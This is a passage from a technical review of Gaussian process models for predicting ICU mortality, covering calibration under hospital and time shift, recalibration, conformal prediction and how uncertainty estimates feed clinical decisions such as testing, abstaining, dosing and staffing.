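Neither model's predicted risks were safe to use. The paper describes fitting the intercept and slope together. If so, about 19% of patients given a 5% risk by the GP died, as did about 59% of those given a 5% risk by the BiLSTM. The intercepts may instead come from separate fits with the slope fixed at 1, because joint fits should give intervals about twice as wide as those published. In that case, the death rates would be roughly 9% and 27%. Depending on the fit, the GP's 5% was too low by a factor of about two to four.

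The calibration results come from one training run of each model, the one with the best validation AUROC. Their confidence intervals account for the sampling of patients but not for the differences between runs, which were large for the AUROC.

With no shift, the GP's predicted risks were not quite extreme enough, as the interval for its calibration slope ran from 1.062 to 1.298 and excluded 1. The paper reports that the GP did not deviate significantly from ideal calibration, but this is true only of the intercept.

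### Less extreme than the network, but not more cautious

Rios and Abu-Hanna attribute the GP's better calibration to its robustness under uncertainty. As evidence, they use unsharpness, the average of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted risk. Unsharpness is low when the predicted risks are close to 0% or 100%. In the later period, it was 0.061 for the GP and 0.025 for the BiLSTM.

For a calibrated model, this average also equals the expected Brier score. The average was 0.061 for the GP, which scored 0.101, and 0.025 for the BiLSTM, which scored 0.109. Both models were therefore overconfident, the BiLSTM much more so.

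The comparison with the no-shift experiment is evidence against this explanation. If the GP had given the later patients large variances, its predicted risks should have moved towards the death rate or, with a prior mean of zero, towards 50%. Either change would have raised the average of p(1 − p), but it fell from 0.089 without a shift to 0.061 with one. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different training and test patients.

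A simpler explanation is that the GP layer makes all predicted risks less extreme, which helped in the later period and slightly overcorrected when there was no shift. Ordinary recalibration can have a similar effect. The BiLSTM's calibration slope was already 0.80 with no shift. If the version trained on CareVue had the same slope within its own period, multiplying its log odds by 0.80 would have raised its slope in the later period from 0.54 to 0.67, close to the GP's 0.71. Rios and Abu-Hanna did not compare the GP with a recalibrated network.

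The change in death rate can't explain the poor calibration. In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) found similar death rates among patients recorded in CareVue (13.8%) and MetaVision (12.9%). This small drop would make an older model's predicted risks slightly too high, with a calibration intercept of about −0.08, but both models' predicted risks were far too low.

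The passage of time alone does not necessarily reduce performance that much either. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, trained a graph neural network on MIMIC-IV stays from 2008 to 2016, after the switch to MetaVision. Its AUROC was 0.878 on held-out stays from the same years, 0.900 for 2017–2019 and 0.896 for 2020–2022. The most likely cause of the drop in the Rios experiment is the difference in how the two systems recorded patients, although the hospital's care may also have changed.

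### Changes that leave patients close to the training data

A GP's predictions and variance can stay the same when outcomes change. Suppose a new treatment halves the odds of death for every patient. A patient who would have had a 10% risk now has a risk of about 5%, but their readings at 48 hours are the same as before. The training data contain just as many similar patients, so the GP still predicts 10% with the same small variance.

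A change in measuring habits can have the same effect. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, distinguish the values staff would record if they measured everything from the values they do record. They define clinical presence shift as a change in what staff measure and when, while the patients and their risks stay the same. Such a shift can still change the relation between the recorded values and the outcome.

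For example, suppose 20% of patients in each of two hospitals have high lactate and a 40% risk of death, and the rest have a 5% risk. Staff test 90% of the patients with high lactate and 30% of the others at hospital A, but 40% and 10% at hospital B.

| Patients | Share at A | Share at B | Death rate at A | Death rate at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, high lactate | 18% | 8% | 40% | 40% |
| Tested, normal lactate | 24% | 8% | 5% | 5% |
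| Not tested | 58% | 84% | 6% | 10% |

Hospitals A and B both have an overall death rate of 12%. At A, staff usually test the sick patients, so few untested patients have high lactate. At B, more sick patients go untested, so a missing lactate test is less reassuring.

A GP trained on 10,000 patients from hospital A, 5,800 of them untested, would give an untested patient at hospital B a risk of 6%, with a 95% range of roughly 5.6% to 6.9%. The true rate of 10% is far outside that range. The narrow range is correct for hospital A, but the patient's features don't indicate that the prediction is now for hospital B.

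A GP can also become more uncertain when patients' risks have not changed. If a new laboratory machine reports slightly different values, for example, patients' recorded values may move away from the training data. The GP's variance then rises, and its predictions make less use of training data that are still valid.

Making predicted risks less extreme does not always improve them. Pike trained models without a GP on MetaVision patients and applied them to later patients in Boston. The three main versions had calibration slopes between 1.18 and 1.28, so their predicted risks were already too moderate. Making them even less extreme for unfamiliar patients would have worsened the calibration.

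### How well measuring habits transfer

Jeanselme's group used the difference between weekdays and weekends in MIMIC-III to test the effect of measuring habits. Patients who did well had fewer laboratory tests in their first day if they arrived at a weekend. The study covered 31,692 patients and 21 tests, and the models predicted survival after the first 24 hours. The group trained each model once on weekday patients and once on an equal number of weekend patients, then tested both versions on the same weekend patients. The transfer loss is the difference in how well the two versions rank patients, and smaller is better.

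Ignoring measurement times and gaps did not make the models transfer better. A recurrent network without this information had an average transfer loss of 0.016. A network that received flags for missing tests and the time since the last one had a loss of 0.011, as did the group's own model, which was also trained to predict which tests would come next and when. But the standard deviations were about 0.01, larger than the differences between the models. The weekend effect within one hospital is also probably smaller than the differences between hospitals.

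Pike made the harder comparison, between Boston and eICU, a database of stays from more than 200 American hospitals. The models predicted death in hospital at 48 hours. One version used summaries of how each patient's readings changed, and another also used the timing and frequency of measurements.

Adding measurement patterns raised the AUROC from 0.870 to 0.876 for later patients in Boston. For 43,878 patients in eICU, the AUROC was 0.819 without the patterns and 0.818 with them. When each hospital counted equally, the model with measurement patterns had a clearly higher average logarithmic penalty. Patterns learned in eICU helped both in eICU hospitals held back from training and in Boston, even when Pike reduced the training group to the size of the Boston group. Training on many hospitals may therefore teach a model which patterns are general, although eICU also differs from MIMIC in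 its patients and definitions.

A classifier that uses the standard deviations of GPs over time may learn measuring habits specific to one hospital. Pike did not test GPs, but in Pike's experiments on timing, the models with measurement patterns were more sensitive to which readings remained. Keeping a quarter of each patient's readings spread over the 48 hours, instead of a random quarter, lowered the average penalty by 0.043 for models with measurement patterns and by 0.007 for models without them.

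### Recalibrating on local patients

The usual remedy for poor calibration is to collect local outcomes and fit a correction:

$$\text{corrected log odds} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here p is the original predicted risk, and a and b are the intercept and slope estimated from local patients. The regression used to measure calibration can also adjust the predictions in this way.

Uddin and colleagues found that a correction fitted at one hospital was not enough for others. Their training procedure deliberately overrepresented deaths, so the raw risks were much too high. A correction fitted on MIMIC-IV patients brought the calibration slope to between 0.90 and 0.98 in all three Boston test groups. When they applied the corrected model unchanged to 54,696 stays in 205 eICU hospitals, the slope was 0.72, although the average risk was nearly right, with an intercept of −0.08. Gradient boosting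 had a better slope there, 0.84, but a worse intercept, −0.40. They conclude that a hospital would need to recalibrate the model locally before using it.

Estimating the correction precisely takes many patients. The slope of the Rios GP, estimated from 7,689 patients, had a 95% interval of ±0.06. With 500 patients, the interval would be about four times as wide, at ±0.24, and a slope of 0.71 would be hard to distinguish from 0.9.

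Recalibration also cannot separate patients to whom the model gives similar risks. In the lactate example, the model from hospital A has a calibration slope of about 0.80 at hospital B, although the patients are the same. Recalibration correctly raises the predicted risk of untested patients from 6% to nearly 10%, but it also wrongly raises the predicted risk of patients with normal lactate from 5% to about 8%.

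Pike found a similar limit in eICU after removing the last 12 hours of readings from complete records. The model that used measurement patterns then had an average penalty 0.018 higher than the simpler model. Recalibrating on records with the same gap reduced the difference to 0.008. When records were instead thinned evenly to a quarter of their readings, retraining on similarly thinned records made the model that used measurement patterns better than the simpler one again, but the retrained model did worse on complete records.

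A GP offers a more gradual way to use local patients. The modeller can add a separate term for each hospital to the latent function, with its own prior variance. If that variance is 0.25, every patient at a new hospital starts with an extra 0.25 of latent variance, because the hospital's term is unknown. For a patient with a latent mean of −1.5 and a variance of 0.25 before this addition, the predicted risk rises from 9% to 11%. About 50 local patients with risks near 10% would reduce the extra variance to 0.05. The predictions therefore include uncertainty about the hospital as well as the patient, but estimating how much hospitals differ requires training data from several of them, and MIMIC has only one.

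### Conformal prediction across hospitals

Conformal prediction also works for yes-or-no outcomes, with any model that gives a risk. For each patient in a calibration group, the researcher calculates a score, which is one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. The researcher then sets the cut-off so that about 90% of these scores are at or below it. A new patient's prediction set contains every outcome whose score is at or below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.6, the set for a patient with a 5% risk of death is "survives", and the set for a patient with a 50% risk contains both outcomes. With a cut-off of 0.3, the second patient's set is empty.

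As with the bands described earlier, the 90% guarantee holds only if new patients come from the same population as the calibration group, which is not the case at a new hospital. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested the consequences on 106,488 patients from 82 eICU hospitals. The study used separate hospitals for training, calibration and testing, and repeated the split ten times. It tested logistic regression, gradient boosting and a small neural network, but not a GP.

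The method chooses a measurement that some hospitals record much more often than others, then sets separate cut-offs for patients with and without that measurement. The table shows, in percentage points, how much this reduced the larger of the two groups' deviations from 90% coverage. The pooled figures combine all test hospitals, and the others average the deviations within each hospital.

| Model | Improvement, hospitals pooled | Improvement within hospitals |
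|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.91 | 0.45 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.34 | −0.23 |
| Neural network | 1.17 | 0.04 |

Most of the improvement disappeared within individual hospitals. One reason is that pooling hospitals lets errors cancel. If coverage is 95% in one hospital and 85% in another of the same size, the pooled coverage is 90%. Another reason is that pooling gives more weight to hospitals where a group is common. None of the differences within hospitals was statistically significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons.

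A more serious problem was that coverage differed by outcome. With gradient boosting, the prediction sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of patients overall, but for only 16.1% of those who died. Because fewer than 11% of patients died, sets that contain only "survives" for nearly every patient can come close to the target coverage while missing most deaths.

Conformal prediction does not remove the need for calibrated risks, either. You and colleagues divided all the predicted odds of death by four and then recomputed the cut-offs. Overall coverage stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%, but coverage of deaths fell to 2.4%. When they multiplied the odds by four instead, coverage of deaths was 59.3%. If a GP underestimated risks at a new hospital as much as the Rios model did in the later period, conformal sets could still have good overall coverage, and the error could go unnoticed.

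Setting separate cut-offs by both risk and outcome raised the coverage of deaths to 90.8%. But the sets then contained both outcomes for 63.7% of patients, which gives a doctor little information about those patients.

### Gaussian processes in more than one hospital

Intensive care models of any kind are rarely tested in other hospitals. *Generalisability of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 355 studies of machine learning models that predict deterioration. Only 39 included a test at another hospital. The AUROC was 0.037 lower on average at the other hospital, and in 39% of cases it fell by more than 0.05. Nearly all 39 studies reported the AUROC, but neither it nor the other common measures, such as sensitivity and specificity, assess calibration.

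The closest test of a GP involves Sepsis Watch, which Duke University developed from its sepsis model. Sepsis Watch keeps that model's combination of a multitask GP and a recurrent network, according to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. In *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, the Duke group trained this model on records from October 2014 to December 2015 and tested it on 39,786 encounters from March to August 2018. The AUROC was 0.943 in the later period and 0.882 for patients from the original period.

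Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, then applied the system to 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. This is good evidence that the whole system can rank emergency patients by risk at another institution. But the patients were not in intensive care, and the GP only filled in missing readings, so the test doesn't show whether a GP's variance can identify unfamiliar patients.

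The study's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, also shows that a high AUROC does not guarantee that a model will be useful at a particular site. The department with the highest AUROC (0.960) had the lowest area under the precision-recall curve (0.177). When the alert threshold was set separately at each site so that one in five alerts was correct, the system caught 76% of sepsis cases at the largest department and 27% at the department with the highest AUROC. The preprint reports no calibration slopes or curves.

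There appears to be no published multi-hospital test of a GP classifier's risks or variances in intensive care. A researcher could run one by training a GP on MIMIC, applying it to each eICU hospital with enough deaths, and comparing the average latent variance at each hospital with the calibration error there. If the variance is a useful warning of unfamiliar conditions, it should be larger in the hospitals where the predicted risks are furthest from the observed death rates.

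## Using the uncertainty to decide what to do

A GP's variance can improve a decision only if staff have options besides treating a patient now or not treating, such as ordering a test, waiting for more readings or referring the patient to a colleague. The variance then helps to identify the patients for whom these options are worthwhile. If staff can only treat now or not treat, the predicted risk is enough, because it already averages over the latent uncertainty.

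The most developed example is a rule for septic shock alarms that abstains when the risk is too uncertain. It did well in testing, but the test did not separate the effect of using the uncertainty from that of the model. Other researchers have used uncertainty to order blood tests, dose an antibiotic and plan staffing, with mixed results. Deferring to staff also has a drawback. In an experiment with 259 clinicians, withholding an AI model's wrong predictions left more patients untreated than using no AI at all.

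### Treat or do not treat

Suppose that failing to treat a patient who needs it costs 9 and treating one who does not costs 1, in any unit the hospital likes. For a patient with risk p, the expected cost is 9p without treatment and 1 − p with it. The two are equal at p = 10%, so staff should treat patients whose risk is higher than that. If a missed case costs m and a needless treatment costs c, the threshold is

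$$z = \frac{c}{c+m}$$

The formula also gives the ratio of benefit to harm implied by a chosen threshold. Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2021), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, give the example of a guideline group that recommends aggressive treatment after a heart attack when the risk of death exceeds 2%. This threshold implies that treating a patient who needs it does 49 times as much good as a needless treatment does harm.

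The expected losses from treating and from not treating a patient are both linear in the patient's risk, p. When p is uncertain, only its mean affects them, so two patients with the same mean risk should get the same treatment even if the variances of their risk estimates differ.

The predicted risk used for the decision has to be averaged over the model's uncertainty. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The best-fitting coefficients of a logistic regression gave him a risk of 5.1%, but averaging over the uncertainty in those coefficients gave 4.7%, so he would not have the biopsy. The gap can be much larger in a GP classifier. For the earlier patient with a latent mean of −1.5, a latent variance of 4 and a predicted risk of 25%, software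 that left out the variance would give Φ(−1.5), or 6.7%, and the patient would go untreated at a 10% threshold.

### What a test is worth

Now suppose staff can order a test before deciding. Two patients each have a predicted risk of 8%. The first patient's risk is well established. The second patient's risk is 2% with probability 0.8 and 32% with probability 0.2, and the test reveals which.

Without the test, the better choice for both patients is not to treat, with an expected loss of 9 × 0.08 = 0.72 each. With it, staff would leave the second patient untreated if the risk turned out to be 2%, for an expected loss of 0.18, and treat if it turned out to be 32%, for an expected loss of 0.68. The average is 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.28. The test therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.44 for the second patient and by nothing for the first, so it is worth ordering only for the second, and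 only if the loss from doing the test is less than 0.44.

For any patient whose uncertain risk p has the average p̄, the value of learning p is

$$V = \min\{9\bar p,\;1-\bar p\} - \mathrm{E}\big[\min\{9p,\;1-p\}\big]$$

A large variance does not guarantee a large value. If a patient's risk is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, its standard deviation is 30 percentage points, compared with 12 for the second patient above, but the value is zero because staff would treat at either risk.

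Riley and colleagues suggest looking at how much of a patient's uncertainty distribution lies on each side of the threshold, and considering more information if the split is inconclusive, such as 60% to 40%. The split can also mislead. If a patient's risk is equally likely to be 9% or 11%, the split is 50% to 50%, yet learning the risk is worth only 0.05, because a wrong choice so close to the threshold does little harm. Learning the risk is worth more, 0.44, for the second patient above, even though the split is 80% to 20%.

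The threshold also depends on the patient. In another example from Riley and colleagues, a man has an estimated 0.5% risk of prostate cancer, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. He might reasonably decline a biopsy if he is 85 and has several other illnesses, but if he is 40 he might want another test because the interval extends to 10%.

The same calculation gives different results for the two patients described earlier, who both have a predicted risk of 25%. For the patient with no latent variance, learning the latent value is worth nothing. For the patient with a latent mean of −1.5 and a variance of 4, it is worth about 0.45, because there is a 54% chance that the true risk is below 10%, which would make treatment the wrong choice.

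Reducing the latent variance takes more similar patients in the training data, and no blood test can reveal a latent value. In a GP that models a patient's readings over time, however, a new reading reduces the uncertainty. Ordering a test or waiting is therefore the natural response to uncertainty about the readings, while referral suits uncertainty about the risk of an unfamiliar kind of patient.

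A small latent variance is not a reason to stop testing either, because the first patient's 8% is well established only for the variables in the model. A new kind of test, such as a scan that showed for certain whether the patient needed treatment, would save the full 0.72.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues ask what it would be worth to remove a model's uncertainty for a whole population. They measure the answer in net benefit, which at a threshold z is

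$$\text{net benefit} = P(\text{true positive}) - P(\text{false positive})\,\frac{z}{1-z}$$

One study fitted a model of death after a heart attack to 1,000 patients from a large trial. At a 2% threshold, the model added 0.0006 to the net benefit of the best policy without a model. The correct model would be expected to add 0.0011. The difference, 0.0005, is the expected value of perfect information. It is equivalent to treating five more patients who need it out of every 10,000, with no extra needless treatments, and it shrinks as the training data grow.

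The researchers estimated this value by refitting the model to many random resamples of the data. A GP classifier could instead provide draws directly from its posterior, but the estimate would be too low if the latent variance were too small.

### Waiting for more readings

Soleimani and colleagues designed a rule for when their joint model of septic shock should raise an alarm. At each prediction, the rule uses the model's distribution for the patient's risk over the next 12 hours to choose between an alarm, no alarm and abstaining until more readings arrive. The penalties are M for a missed case, F for a false alarm and A for the delay caused by abstaining.

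The rule compares near-worst costs rather than average ones. If U and L are the upper and lower ends of the interval for the risk, for example its 95th and 5th percentiles, the three costs are

$$\text{no alarm: } M\,U \qquad \text{alarm: } F\,(1-L) \qquad \text{abstain: } A$$

and the rule chooses the smallest. Take M = 9 and F = 1 as before, and A = 0.8. For the patient with a well-established risk of 8%, the costs are 0.72, 0.92 and 0.80, so there is no alarm. For the patient whose risk is 2% or 32%, they are 2.88, 0.98 and 0.80, so the rule abstains.

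An older approach sets a fixed referral band around the threshold. It uses the predicted risk in place of both U and L, so with these costs it abstains on every patient with a predicted risk between 8.9% and 20%. Both patients are at 8%, just below the band, so neither gets an alarm or an abstention. Widening the band to include the second patient would also include the first and everyone else at 8%. The argument for the interval rule is that it can treat the two patients differently.

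But the interval rule does not minimise the expected cost. Without the option to abstain, it would raise an alarm for the second patient (0.98 against 2.88), although an alarm has a higher expected cost than no alarm (0.92 against 0.72). A hospital that already counts a missed case as nine times worse than a false alarm would be adding more caution by using this rule. The rule also gives abstaining the same cost for every patient, but waiting is useful only if new readings are likely to arrive in time. Soleimani and colleagues made their last prediction 15 minutes before shock, when waiting is much more dangerous than two days earlier.

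The test used the 788 MIMIC-II patients and five predictions per patient described earlier. The competing methods used the fixed band because they give only a single risk. For each method, the researchers tried many cost values and recorded the highest sensitivity at which more than half the alarms were correct. An abstention before shock counted as a missed case.

| Method | Abstention rule | Sensitivity with precision above 50% |
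|---|---|---|
| Joint model | Interval | 68% |
| Same kind of GP, fitted first | Fixed band | 51% |
| Spline curves, fitted first | Fixed band | 40% |
| Support vector machine | Fixed band | 21% |
| Logistic regression | Fixed band | 18% |
| Recurrent neural network | Fixed band | 12% |

The researchers estimate that each alarm takes a caregiver 30 to 40 minutes, so at a precision of 50%, staff would spend 60 to 80 minutes per correct alarm.

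The paper also plots sensitivity against the share of predictions on which each method made a decision. The joint model had the highest sensitivity at every share, including when no method abstained, so some of its advantage must come from something other than abstaining. Measuring how much the interval adds over a fixed band would require applying both rules to the joint model, with the fixed band using the model's average risk. The researchers did not report that comparison.

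### Choosing which tests to order

Staff can also reduce uncertainty by ordering a test instead of waiting for the next routine one, but testing can harm the patient. Cheng, Prasad and Engelhardt (2018), in *An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units*, point out that about 95% of intensive care patients have low haemoglobin by their third day, and that blood sampling accounts for almost half of the variation in how much transfused blood patients need.

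They developed a rule for ordering four tests: white blood cell count, lactate, creatinine and blood urea nitrogen. The data came from 6,060 patients in MIMIC-III, 3,636 for training and 2,424 for testing. A multitask GP converted each record into hourly estimates of 17 variables, with standard deviations. The rule then came from reinforcement learning, in which software learns from past decisions which actions lead to the highest total reward. Ordering a test earned a reward in three situations:

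- The patient's SOFA score for organ failure had risen by at least two points in an hour.
- Staff started a treatment such as antibiotics or mechanical ventilation in the next hour.
- The GP's forecast for the test was unusually far from its last result.

Each order also had a penalty of exp(−Δ/6), where Δ is the number of hours since the last such test. The penalty fell from 0.85 after one hour to 0.37 after six and 0.02 after a day. The software recommended a test only if ordering it looked better on all four components, with some leeway on this penalty. It also added a test at the end of any 24 hours without a recommendation.

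For patients in the test set, the rule recommended 12,358 white cell counts, 44% fewer than the 22,172 that staff had ordered. For lactate, which staff ordered least often, the reduction was 27%.

To calculate these reductions, the researchers counted only the first recommendation when the rule recommended a test several times in a row and staff had not ordered one in between. They argue that this is fair because the later recommendations assume that nobody acted on the first. But they had also tuned the rule so that its total number of recommendations roughly matched the number of real orders in the training data. Much of the reduction may therefore come from this way of counting.

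Cheng and colleagues also measured how informative the tests were by comparing the GP's forecast just before each test with its estimate from the whole record. The average difference was about twice as large for the recommended tests as for those staff ordered, for example 0.38 against 0.19 for lactate. This comparison is partly circular, because the rule earned rewards for a similar difference and the same GP's estimates served as the true values.

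The recommended tests also came earlier than those staff ordered. Within the 48 hours before a treatment, the first recommended white cell count came 13.2 hours before the treatment, compared with 9.1 hours for the first one staff ordered. For lactate, the figures were 15.9 and 14.4 hours. It is unknown whether doctors would have started treatment sooner, because nobody followed the recommendations.

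The GP's standard deviations were among the rule's inputs, but the reward for information ignored them. If the last result was y and the GP's forecast has mean m and standard deviation s, the expected squared change is

$$\mathrm{E}\big[(f-y)^2\big] = (m-y)^2 + s^2$$

where f is the true current value. The reward used only the gap between m and y. In the earlier example with a six-hour length-scale, a patient whose last reading was exactly average has a forecast that stays at average. Six hours later the gap is zero and the reward for a new test is zero, although the standard deviation has risen to 0.94. Adding s² would correct this. Even then, the reward would measure how much a result is likely to change and not whether the change would alter the treatment, which is what made the test worth 0.44 in the example above.

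### Keeping a drug within its window

When a decision depends on whether a quantity falls within a range, the spread of the model's prediction directly affects the decision. Dosing piperacillin, a common antibiotic in intensive care, is an example. Too low a concentration in the blood may not control the infection, and too high a concentration can be toxic. Hospitals do not routinely measure the concentration, and results are often slow.

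*Development and evaluation of uncertainty quantifying machine learning models* (Verhaeghe, Dhaese and colleagues, 2022) compares a GP with a quantile ensemble for predicting drug concentrations in patients on a continuous infusion in Ghent. The researchers had 752 measurements from 282 patients and set the therapeutic window at 91 to 160 mg/L. The ensemble has three gradient boosting models. One predicts the concentration, and the other two predict an upper and a lower limit, from which the researchers calculated a standard deviation for each patient.

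One patient's case shows how this could help a doctor. The ensemble predicted a concentration of 124 mg/L with a standard deviation of 27.4, and the paper reports a 76.1% probability that the concentration was within the window, 13.4% that it was too low and 10.5% that it was too high. (Those probabilities imply a standard deviation of 29; with 27.4, the probability of being within the window would be 79%.) The measured concentration was 130 mg/L. A standard pharmacokinetic model, which describes how the body distributes and clears the drug, had predicted 161 mg/L, just above the window.

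The researchers tested both methods on 42 held-out patients, with and without an earlier measurement from the same patient. Their calibration error is twice the average gap between stated and actual coverage over all interval widths, so an error of 0.29 means an average gap of about 14 percentage points.

| | GP, no earlier measurement | Ensemble, no earlier measurement | GP, earlier measurement | Ensemble, earlier measurement |
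|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Average standard deviation (mg/L) | 41 | 23 | 29 | 18 |
| Variation in standard deviation between predictions (mg/L) | 4.3 | 11.4 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| Root mean squared error (mg/L) | 37.4 | 34.3 | 34.0 | 32.9 |

The GP's intervals were too wide, and its standard deviation was nearly the same for every patient. For a patient with a predicted concentration of 124 mg/L, a standard deviation of 18 mg/L gives a 94% probability that the concentration is within the window, while a standard deviation of 29 mg/L gives 76%. A doctor might measure the concentration in the second case but not in the first.

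Verhaeghe and colleagues conclude that the GP's uncertainty has no real clinical value, and they treat its fixed spread as a limitation of GPs. The fixed spread comes more from assuming that the noise is the same for every patient than from GPs themselves. When an earlier measurement was available, the GP's average standard deviation was smaller than its root mean squared error, yet its intervals were too wide. This happens when most errors are small and a few are very large. A GP fitted to the logarithm of the concentration would give wider intervals at higher concentrations, but Verhaeghe and colleagues report no such model.

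The ensemble's advantage disappeared on 46 measurements from 15 patients in Groningen, where doses were lower. Both methods predicted concentrations that were much too high. Without an earlier measurement, the calibration error was 0.62 for the ensemble and 0.39 for the GP. The GP's intervals were wider and so contained more of the measured concentrations.

Neither method became noticeably less certain. The average standard deviation rose from 23 to 26 mg/L for the ensemble and from 41 to 43 mg/L for the GP, though with only 15 patients the exact figures mean little. A GP's variance cannot detect a change that does not appear in its inputs, and this GP's inputs did not include the dose or otherwise show that the patients were on a different regimen.

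### Planning staff for a whole unit

A decision about a group of patients depends on how uncertain their total need is. Yang, Feelders and Siebes (2026), in *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions*, used risk predictions to decide how many nurses to call in. Their risk model is an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, rather than a GP, and it predicts whether each MIMIC-IV patient will need vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, within 24 hours.

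The method adds up the patients' risks p and includes a buffer for chance:

$$\text{nurses needed} = \sum_i p_i + 1.28\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}$$

rounded up to a whole number. For 30 patients who each have a 10% risk, the expected number needing vasopressors is 3, the standard deviation is 1.6, and the method calls for 6 nurses. Before adding the risks, it smooths them over six hours and raises them to the power 1.2. The researchers call the result "risk-calibrated", but this step lowers every risk, for example from 10% to 6%, so a model that was calibrated before it would not be calibrated afterwards.

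In simulations with 30 patients, nurses needed two hours' notice and worked eight-hour shifts. The table shows averages over repeated samples of patients.

| Staffing rule | Staffing cost | Shortage (nurse-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number only | 19.9 | 22.9 |
| Expected number plus buffer from the risks | 22.9 | 16.9 |
| Full method, with smoothing and adjusted risks | 23.4 | 16.6 |
| Expected number plus fixed buffer | 26.9 | 14.7 |
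| Respond to current need | 33.9 | 14.4 |
| Perfect foresight | 19.3 | 0 |

Adding a buffer reduced the shortage, as extra staff always would. The risk-based buffer cost less than the fixed one but left a larger shortage. The researchers did not test a smaller fixed buffer with a cost of 22.9, which would have shown whether adjusting the buffer to the patients helps.

The buffer uses only p(1 − p), so it represents only aleatoric uncertainty. It also assumes that the patients' outcomes are independent. But an error in the model can affect many patients at once, and adding more patients does not cancel it out. Suppose that all 30 patients have the same risk, which is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. The average risk is still 10%, but the standard deviation of the total rises from 1.6 to 2.9, and the unit would need 7 nurses under this method.

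A GP over patients could account for this, because its posterior includes the correlations between patients' latent values. The stress tests by Yang and colleagues suggest that doing so would matter. Random noise in the predictions left the shortage almost unchanged at 16.4 nurse-hours, but multiplying every risk by 0.7 raised it to 30.3.

### When deferring does harm

All these uses depend on accurate uncertainty estimates. Suppose the test in the first example costs 0.1, so that testing the second patient gains 0.34. If a GP swaps the two patients' uncertainties, the hospital tests the first patient at a cost of 0.1 for no benefit and misses the 0.34 gain from testing the second. A fixed band around the threshold avoids this mistake because it treats the two patients alike. Few studies have shown that a GP's variance identifies the right patients (see the section on testing the uncertainty).

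A model's uncertainty estimate can also be too small for every patient. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* trained 59,400 models to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant and applied them all to the same 100 patients. When the models differed only in their random sample of 400 training patients, the central 95% of a patient's predicted risks spanned 22 percentage points on average. With samples of 10,000, the span fell to 4 points. But when the models also differed in type, variable definitions and the hospital that supplied the data, the span was 39 points even with 10,000 patients.

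At a 10% threshold, an average of 11% of these models would have led to a different decision from the majority, compared with 1% when only the sample varied. A GP's latent variance mostly reflects variation from the sample, so with a large training set, a rule based on that variance would refer very few patients, even where another reasonable model would lead to a different decision.

The researchers still think that withholding predictions based on fewer than about ten similar patients is a good start. By the earlier approximation for a GP classifier with a logistic link, ten patients correspond to a latent variance of about 0.4 at a risk of 50% and 1.1 at a risk of 10%, so a single cut-off on the variance would require more similar patients at a risk of 10% than at 50%.

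A referral rule can also make the workload unpredictable. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025), which used medical images, most of the uncertainty estimates were close to zero, so a small change in the cut-off sometimes sharply increased referrals, up to every image. As the uncertainty-based methods referred more images, their accuracy on the remaining ones rose, while models trained to decide when to defer got worse once they had referred about 15% or 40% of images, depending on the model.

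However well the patients are chosen, referring them to staff helps only if the staff have better information than the model. For a patient with a well-established risk of 8%, a doctor who knows only the model's inputs cannot reduce the expected cost below 0.72. Staff may also do worse after a referral than they would have without a model.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician read nine written cases and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The first three cases had no AI predictions. For the other six, one randomly chosen group saw every prediction, and the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that the researchers knew to be wrong. To imitate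 an imperfect system, the researchers also withheld some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those withheld. The table covers the decisions for which the AI was wrong or withheld its prediction.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

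Withholding the incorrect predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still left out 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than without AI. If missing a case is nine times as harmful as giving a needless treatment, leaving out needed treatments is the worse error. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, or given more weight to the conditions that still had predictions. The comparison with no AI is weaker than the one between the two groups, because the cases without AI always came first. The study also used written descriptions of hospital patients, not real patients in intensive care.

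Deferring a decision can bring in new information. The septic shock rule abstains until more readings arrive, a test order produces a result, and clinicians at the bedside can see things that the record leaves out. This is a reason to refer patients because of epistemic uncertainty rather than because their risk is close to 50%. When a patient is unlike those in the training data, a doctor may know something that the data do not contain. If the treatment threshold is 10%, a patient with a well-established 50% risk needs treatment rather than a second opinion.

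Referral can affect some groups more than others. Riley and colleagues describe a Bayesian model of emergency care among patients starting chemotherapy, whose predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups. A rule based on uncertainty would refer Black patients more often. That would help them if the clinicians made better decisions than the model. Otherwise, they would benefit less from the model than other patients.

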